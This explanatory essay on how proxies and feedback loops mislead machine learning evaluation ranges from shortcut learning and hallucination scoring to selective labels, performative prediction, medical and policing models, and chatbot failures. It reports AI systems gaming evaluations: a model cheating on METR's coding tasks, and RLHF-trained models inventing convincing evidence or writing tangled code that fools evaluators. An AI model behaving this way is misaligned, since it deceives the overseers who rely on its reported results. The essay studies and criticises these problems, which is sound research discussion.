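Unlike the horse classifier, which learned from labelled pictures, an unsupervised model learns from data that nobody has labelled for a particular task. Developers then build other models on top of it, so one shortcut can spread to all of them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested this with PubMedCLIP, which had learned to match medical images with their captions. They used it as the basis for a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

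Researchers combined a small set of recent X-rays with a large older one, as a hospital might have done early in the pandemic. The older set came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and predated COVID-19, so all its patients were negative. The recent set, from the website GitHub, contained both positive and negative patients. The test included 70 X-rays of each kind.

| Negative X-rays in the test | Number | Wrongly classified as COVID-19 |
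|---|---|---|
| From the NIH | 45 | 0 |
| From GitHub | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| All | 70 | 10 (14%) |

The classifier had a false alarm rate of 40 per cent on the GitHub pictures, which were more varied than the NIH pictures and more like those a hospital would see. The average of its accuracy on positive patients and its accuracy on negative patients was still 88.6 per cent, because the easy NIH pictures raised it. The false alarm rate is a rough estimate, since it comes from only 25 pictures, but even half that rate would be far too high for a diagnostic tool.

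Kauffmann and colleagues found the cause with a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of patches, one from each picture. PubMedCLIP correctly rated pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar, but much of the similarity came from written annotations on both images rather than the lungs.

Comparing the error rates for the two sources would also have revealed a problem, but only to someone who knew which source each picture came from. The similarity maps required neither that information nor any diagnoses, although a person still had to recognize that the bright patches were text.

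In another experiment, the same researchers built a simple detector for manufacturing defects, which compared each picture of a product with pictures of good ones. When they switched to a method of shrinking the pictures that gives smoother, better images, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. The detector had been relying partly on fine visual noise, which the new method removed. A factory engineer would have had good reason to expect the change to be an improvement. When the researchers blurred the pictures first, so that the detector could not rely on the noise, it performed well with both methods.

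*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported these effects, at least in some cases, for every detector in the study. Kauffmann and colleagues later presented their work as the first to show that the effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, but it mainly adds evidence that a shortcut can pass from a general-purpose model to the tools people build on it. Kauffmann's team also blames the learning method more than the data. PubMedCLIP learned by matching pictures with text, and words printed on a picture often help with that.

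### When guessing earns more than admitting ignorance

The source tag was an accident in the data, but sometimes the scoring rule itself rewards behaviour that people don't want. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that was trained to score points in a pinball video game and learned to outscore people. It did this without using the flippers, by nudging the table, which the software allowed far more than a real machine would.

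In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. They prove that a model can produce falsehoods after this stage even if the text contains none. Any language model assigns a probability to each sentence, so we can turn it into a checker that accepts a statement when its probability is high enough. Suppose we test this checker on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones. Then:

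Rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × the checker's error rate − two corrections

A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones, as long as two corrections to this relationship are small. The first is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. The second is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the training text.

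Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays it has not seen using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method uses the share of facts that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much is missing from it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong after pretraining.

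A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know", so OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, denies that hallucinations are inevitable. Later training doesn't teach models to do this, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy.

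They propose to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4*p* − 3. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of two-thirds.)

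| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | Abstain |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and each answers 70 correctly. On the remaining 30, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting 6 right and 24 wrong. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the guesser wins by 76 points to 70. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its score drops to 76 − 72 = 4, and the model that abstained wins with 70.

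Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't change much while the main tests reward guessing. They want the main tests to penalize wrong answers and to state the value of *t* in the instructions, so a model can adjust to it.

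### How much the scoring explains

The mathematics of the penalty is sound, but it doesn't show how many of the falsehoods in real models come from the way benchmarks are scored. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and counting their false statements. Developers also train models on users' approval, which can reward bluffing too, since users may like a confident answer.

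The penalty also works only if a model can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right. A model that is 90 per cent confident in answers that are right half the time will keep answering, and will lose an average of one point per question when *t* is 0.75. The low score would at least reveal the problem, whereas under the usual rule the same model would gain an average of half a point per question. Earlier research that Kalai and colleagues cite suggests that models' internal activity carries some information about whether an answer is correct, so training may be able to improve their confidence estimates.

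Someone also has to choose the threshold *t*. A person trying to remember the name of a film may welcome a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right, but a nurse checking a dose would not. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a mistake would do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the use. Their scheme therefore treats a wrong birthday and a wrong dose alike. Stating the threshold makes the rule clear, but the rule may still be wrong for a particular user.

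The scheme also needs accurate grading. Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model to grade at least some answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that such a grader may occasionally accept a bluff, which would then go unpenalised. Other benchmarks contain faulty tests that reject correct answers, and the scheme would penalise those answers.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the research in May 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) keeps both parts of the explanation, but its new title emphasizes evaluation. It reports that hallucinations persist in state-of-the-art models despite remedies such as access to search. Search can't remove the incentive, because a model that finds no clear answer still gains by guessing.

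### Three scores for the same model

A month later, an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

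In some runs the model cheated, meaning it raised its score in ways the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
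| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts tasks of a certain length ten times, succeeding three times, failing three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluators discard those attempts and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent, so it would be shorter than these tasks in the first case, equal to their length in the second and longer in the third.

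METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its usual method best measures how often the model does the task as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

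METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

If METR missed cheating in a run, that run counted as an honest success in all three estimates, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high.

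## Predictions that change the evidence against them

People usually act on predictions about other people, and their actions can affect the evidence of whether those predictions were right. This doesn't happen with a benchmark question, which has the same right answer whatever a model predicts. For example, if a bank expects an applicant to default and refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid it. If doctors expect a patient to die and withhold treatment, his death seems to confirm the prediction. In both cases, someone could check the records carefully and still find no sign of a mistake.

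### Outcomes that nobody sees

Data have selective labels when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could record. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank sees repayment only on loans it makes, and an employer sees job performance only for people it hires. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail has the same problem, because a court can't learn what a defendant jailed until trial would have done if released.

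Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on 1,000 loan applications.

| Model's decision | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Refuse | Unknown | Unknown | 400 |

The bank can see that 60 of its 600 approvals were mistakes, but it can't see how many of its refusals were. A decision is right if the bank approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. If all 400 refused applicants would have repaid, only 54 per cent of the bank's decisions were right. If they would all have defaulted, the figure is 94 per cent. The 90 per cent repayment rate among approved borrowers doesn't narrow this range. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research which found that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies.

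Training has the same problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls learning only from accepted cases the naive solution. For example, a loan officer might approve applicants without steady jobs only if they mention a wealthy relative. If the records don't include the relatives, a model trained on the loans she approved will learn that people without steady jobs usually repay.

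Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it contains too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this correction often fails here, even if the records include everything relevant. One reason is that if a bank refuses everyone below a certain income, it has no such borrowers to give more weight to. They propose filling some of the gaps with experts' judgements where experts consistently agree. This is reasonable when the experts are reliable, but experts who learned from the same incomplete records may all make the same mistake.

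### Predictions that alter the outcome

A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

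In ordinary machine learning, engineers assume that the data come from a fixed distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of cases and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues let this distribution depend on the model. If *θ* stands for the model's settings, *D*(*θ*) is the distribution that results when people use the model with those settings. The performative risk is the model's average loss on that distribution:

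PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *Z* is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the loss and E means the average. Changing *θ* changes both the predictions and the cases used to judge them.

For example, a bank might lend to a group of borrowers of whom 10 per cent would default at its basic interest rate. It raises the rate in line with predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk. After each round of loans, the bank retrains its model on the latest results.

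| Round | Predicted default rate | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

At 20 per cent the model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it helped to produce would leave it unchanged. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the equivalent point that those data cannot refute the claim that the model is the best one. Yet borrowers now default at twice the basic rate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if the loss function meets certain conditions and the data do not respond too sharply to the model. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point to the actual risk, the bank's predictions would keep climbing.

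"Performative Prediction" also defines a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest possible performative risk. This doesn't guarantee good outcomes either, because a model can lower its performative risk by making outcomes easier to predict, whether or not they are good for anyone. Suppose the loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with a default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. The stable prediction of 20 per cent has a loss of 0.16. Predicting that nobody will default has a lower loss, 0.10, and keeps defaults at 10 per cent. But in a group with a basic default rate of 40 per cent, the lowest loss comes from predicting that everyone will default, and the resulting interest charges raise the actual rate to 90 per cent.

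Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and afterwards looks too pessimistic. Officials who judged the forecast only by its accuracy might discard it even though it had saved lives.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A hospital trains a model on patients who did not receive a certain treatment. The model then predicts a 70 per cent risk of death for each of 200 new patients. Treatment would cut their risk to 40 per cent, but the doctors take the high score to mean that treatment is futile, so they withhold it.

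| What the doctors do | Deaths among the 200 | How the prediction of 70% looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold treatment because of the score | 140 | Perfectly calibrated |
| Treat everyone | 80 | 30 points too high |

A model is calibrated if 70 per cent of the patients to whom it assigns a 70 per cent risk have the predicted outcome. The prediction was correct for untreated patients, but the doctors needed to know how much treatment would help, and the model had no data on that. A calibration check would reassure the doctors after 60 avoidable deaths, but would suggest a fault in the model if they had saved those patients.

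In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, the philosopher Mayli Mertens (2024) considers a coma patient whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. Mertens calls such a prediction transformative if the patient would otherwise have recovered, and operative if he would have died anyway but the prediction changed how he died. Suppose treatment would have killed none of the 200 patients who could survive without it. Then the prediction was operative for 80 of those who died and transformative for 60, but the records of the two groups look the same. Mertens argues that it may be impossible to tell the two kinds of prediction apart afterwards, so doctors receive no "error signal" and may repeat the mistake.

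A prediction can also become wrong after people start using it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If ECMO later improves enough to help some of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

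van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when such harm escapes the usual checks. They consider a hospital that treats patients only if a model's prediction is above some threshold. Their measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, with ties counting as half. In their definitions, a model is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the previous treatment policy.

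The main example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. It reserves the treatment for the patients most likely to survive six months, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Slow-growing: survivors per 100 | Fast-growing: survivors per 100 | AUC |
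|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80 | 50 | 0.66 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 80 | 30 | 0.75 |

The model ranks patients better after 20 more of them have died, because the gap between the two groups has widened.

The main result is that some models in this setting are both self-fulfilling and harmful. This result assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that they now treat one group and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment helps both groups, treating only those with the better outlook always makes the model self-fulfilling. The model does harm if doctors used to treat everyone, because a rise in AUC then means the patients they stopped treating do worse, but if they used to treat no one, the same rise means the newly treated patients do better.

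Van Amsterdam's team also proves that if a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated in use, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference. This applies to the 200 patients, who went untreated like the patients in the training data. By the paper's definition, the model did not harm them, since they did no worse than they would have under the old policy. The 60 avoidable deaths appear only when the patients' results are compared with those they would have had with treatment, so a hospital that compares its results only with its own past results will miss them.

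The proofs cover only models that divide patients into two groups, and the study used no patient data. In its simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects, but simulations can't show how often this happens in hospitals. Even so, monitoring how well models predict can miss this kind of harm, and according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI centres on such monitoring.

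### Patrols and the crimes they discover

A crime forecast that directs patrols can change crime records without changing the amount of crime, because officers discover crimes mostly where they patrol. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other areas, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

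Lum and Isaac then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software, to the records for each day of 2011. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would have targeted Black people for extra policing at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity came directly from the existing records. To study feedback, they simulated police finding 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted places and other places widened.

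Recorded crime is a proxy for crime, much as spending was for health need, but the forecasts also change how much crime is recorded. They would therefore seem increasingly accurate to someone who checked them against later police records.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home, where the survey estimates place drug use. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that drug crime was useful because the records could be compared with independent evidence, and that the feedback result did not depend on the survey. Lum is right about the survey, but the result does depend on the 20 per cent increase, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

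*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, each represented by a colour. Each day he draws a ball, goes to the neighbourhood it represents, and puts the ball back. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would send him to B 52.4 per cent of the time, but B's share tends towards 100 per cent. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, 200 days of patrols will add about 10 balls for A and 11 for B. B then gets more visits, which produce more records. Those records reflect the extra patrols as well as B's higher crime rate, which had already increased the patrols.

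This result applies to the very long run. By a rough calculation from the same rule, if the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B and no ball leaves it, the number for B must grow by a factor of about 31 billion before A's share falls to 10 per cent. The drift is faster if the crime rates differ more or old records expire. When Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts, giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of removal per round, nearly all patrols went to the district that should have had 56.7 per cent of them. Crimes reported by residents reduce the distortion because they don't depend on patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula gives that district about 60 per cent of patrols.

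Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that requires no change to the forecasting software. Suppose police spend 900 days in A and 100 in B, and discover a crime on a tenth of the days in each, giving them 90 records for A and 10 for B. If they randomly keep 10 per cent of A's records and 90 per cent of B's, they will have about 9 for each, which reflects the equal crime rates. This works in the simulations, but it requires police to keep visiting both places and to discover crime equally well in each. The researchers acknowledge that their solutions may fail if discovered and reported crime don't reflect the true crime rate.

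### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the bank and policing examples, a model's predictions distort the data collected later. Human decisions can also distort the data before anyone builds a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

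One of the project's methods learned readable rules, including that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher.

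Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

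Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 of the patients, and it also rated asthma as protective. It predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they also received earlier or more aggressive care. Testing could not reveal the mistake, because the test patients had received the same kind of care. Correcting the model would probably lower its score on those patients slightly. The researchers recognised the error because they could read the rule and already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. They would have had more trouble spotting a false pattern that sounded plausible.

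Whether the original model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out that it works well for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under normal care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

If a hospital had used the unrepaired model to send asthmatics home, their deaths would eventually have contradicted its predictions, whereas the deaths of the 200 untreated patients appeared to confirm the score. But the evidence against the model would have come from patients it had harmed.

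### Randomised exceptions

To find out how people turned down by a system would have done if accepted, someone has to accept some of them anyway. If a bank chooses these applicants at random, they will on average resemble the rest of the refused group, but not if it chooses the most promising ones.

Suppose the bank approves 40 of the 400 applicants its model refused, choosing them by lottery, and 28 repay. It can then estimate that 70 per cent of the refused group, or 280 people, would have repaid, and that the model's decisions were right in about 540 + 120 = 660 cases out of 1,000. Because the sample is small, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 72 per cent, but this range is much narrower than the original 54 to 94.

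The bank may still be right to refuse the group if it can only cover its costs when, say, 85 per cent of borrowers repay. But it can now look for kinds of applicants within the group who repay more often, and add them to the training data. It can also limit its losses by making small loans, or by choosing more exceptions from applicants who only just failed. If it approves 1 in 5 of these applicants and 1 in 50 of the others, it has to count each result from the former 5 times and each result from the latter 50 times when estimating the repayment rate for the whole group.

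Hospitals can hold back the model instead. Van Amsterdam's team recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. Comparing their patients' average outcomes shows whether using the model helps, but not necessarily whether the treatment would. If doctors without the model also left the 200 patients untreated, both groups would have a death rate of 70 per cent and the trial would show no difference. To reveal the missed benefit, the hospital would have to randomise the treatment itself. If it treated 100 of the patients, it could expect about 40 deaths among them and 70 among the 100 left untreated.

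Existing differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace a lottery. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out, one person might have accepted an applicant whom another refused. If a bank assigns applications to strict and lenient loan officers at random, the lenient officers' extra approvals provide some of the missing outcomes, though none for applicants whom every officer would refuse. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that AI developers could similarly learn from patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. But these patients may be unusual, because their doctors or families had some reason to disagree with the prediction.

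The ethical objection to randomisation is that it exposes people to harm in order to collect data. Caruana and colleagues say it is usually unethical to randomise or modify patients' care for this purpose. To measure how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics without hospital care, researchers would have to send some of them home, and some would probably die. Caruana wrote on a 2017 slide that it is "Not ethical to collect correct data for asthma".

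This objection is very strong when the exception withholds care that doctors have good reason to think works. It is weaker when the exception offers something the system would have refused, though this can do harm too. A borrower who can't repay may end up worse off, and a defendant released by lottery may hurt someone who never agreed to the experiment. Continuing treatment for a coma patient may prolong his suffering or go against his wishes, and it uses resources that other patients need.

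Refusing to randomise also has risks, because a hospital that adopts an untested model changes how it treats people without a comparison group that could reveal any harm. The case for a lottery is strongest when doctors don't know whether a treatment helps and there isn't enough of it for everyone. If a hospital has 10 machines and 30 patients who might benefit equally, it must turn 20 patients away however it chooses. Choosing by lottery would let the doctors find out whether the machines helped.

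## Users who are satisfied with wrong answers

A user who believes a chatbot's wrong answer has no reason to complain about it, which leaves a gap in the company's records. Banks have a similar gap because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how often users accept wrong answers. They took a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of over a million exchanges with ChatGPT. WildChat's users got free access between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details.

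Potts and Sudhof sorted failures by the user's reaction. A failure is visible if the user noticed it and reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request, and invisible if the user missed it or did not react. A conversation is mixed if the user objected to one problem but missed another.

| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
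| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

A company that waited for complaints would learn of only about a fifth of the failed conversations. The study divides invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can show several.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops writing before the request is resolved |
| Silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question |
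| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The chatbot keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier statement without admitting it |
| Partial recovery | Someone spots a problem, but the correction is incomplete |
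| Mystery failure | The user's goal is not met and no other type explains why |

The first three are the most common, and the walkaway is the most common of all, but it doesn't show that the user was satisfied. Someone who sees at once that an answer is useless may close the window without saying so, and the company can't tell that they noticed the failure. The 79 per cent is therefore the share of failures that left no trace in the user's messages, and the share that fooled people must be smaller.

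The length of the conversations also matters. In 63 per cent of them the user wrote only one message, and so had no chance to object later. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures drops to 50 per cent. Judging from Potts and Sudhof's figures, single-message conversations seem to account for most of the invisible failures, although the two deny this. If half the failures in longer conversations were invisible, those conversations can't have had more than 13,189 invisible failures, which is the number of visible and mixed failures in the whole sample. At least 36,000 or so of the 49,368 invisible failures must then have been in conversations where the user wrote once.

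### A model as the judge

The labels came from Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than the ones in the conversations. Opus and two other models tagged each turn with signals, 50 about the chatbot (such as a factual error) and 13 about the user (such as frustration). Opus then chose the final label from a short report of these tags, without seeing the conversation. As a check, GPT-5.4 did the same for 10,000 conversations, and Potts and Sudhof report that its labels matched those from Opus 94 per cent of the time.

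This figure is flattering, because it averages four yes-or-no judgements about each conversation, one for each label. If one model chooses "invisible" and the other "no failure", they still agree that the conversation is neither visible nor mixed. The models disagreed about the four labels in 9, 4, 7 and 4 per cent of cases, and each conversation on which they differed counts twice:

Conversations with different labels = (9 + 4 + 7 + 4) ÷ 2 = 12 per cent

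When both models read the conversations instead of the report, the same calculation gives about 28 per cent. The models probably agreed with each other more often when using the report because they shared the same summary, and both would repeat any mistake in it. The tags that went into the summary were also less reliable for the chatbot's errors than for the user's complaints. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.49 on whether an answer contained a factual error and 0.70 on whether the user had corrected the chatbot.

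Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations to develop their categories, but they measured only how well models agreed with each other, not with people. They argue that a much more capable model can reliably detect an older one's failures. This is plausible for a false date or a broken program, but not for judging what a user wanted. Someone who typed one line and received a poem may have been delighted with it, even if Opus labelled it a silent mismatch. It is safer to treat the overall failure rate of 63 per cent as one model's judgement than as a measurement.

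To see whether the pattern persists, the researchers had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The fall is encouraging, although Opus's own answers were among those it graded. We can learn little from the invisibility of the remaining failures, because no user read the new answers and so none could have objected.

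Users seem to object more when they can check an answer. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where a program that won't run is evidence that the chatbot's answer was wrong. Silent mismatches were most closely associated with creative writing.

### How training on approval can reward error

Companies use people's reactions to train chatbots as well as to monitor them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score predicts how much people would approve of an answer, and their approval is a proxy for whether the answer is right.

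Suppose a share *c* of a model's answers is right, and evaluators approve a share *a* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then:

Approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Training can raise approval by making more answers right, which increases *c*, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which increases *f*. In this invented example, evaluators approve 90 per cent of right answers in either style:

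Plain answers, 50 per cent right, *f* = 0.40: approval = 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 65 per cent

Polished answers, 45 per cent right, *f* = 0.65: approval = 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.65 = 76 per cent

Training would favour the polished style even though it is wrong more often. If the evaluators caught every wrong answer, *f* would be zero and polish could help only by making right answers easier to recognise. (Benchmarks that reward guessing can push a model towards bluffing without any human judge.)

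In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

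| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, reward model for this task | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the models' accuracy. The evaluators were no less diligent afterwards. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the programs than before. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and it learned to write tangled programs that also passed the evaluators' simple tests. One of these programs passed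 every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the untrained model's program.

### A flaw in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenged these results after rerunning the reading experiment with the original code. They became suspicious because their trained models chose the same letter for about 98 per cent of the questions. The code cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the trained model could seldom work out the right answer. The code also never gave the reward model the passage, so the reward model could not check whether an answer was right.

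Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. With the general reward model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not explain everything else that went wrong. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had cut off about 30 per cent of the programming problems.

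Wen's team defend both choices as realistic in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that people with little time can't check every answer against a long document. But a hurried person can still look up a sentence or two, whereas the reward model had no access to the document. The experiment is good evidence that evaluators accept more wrong answers when training cannot reward right ones, but it doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

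Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' feedback. They distinguish this feedback from the ratings of paid annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

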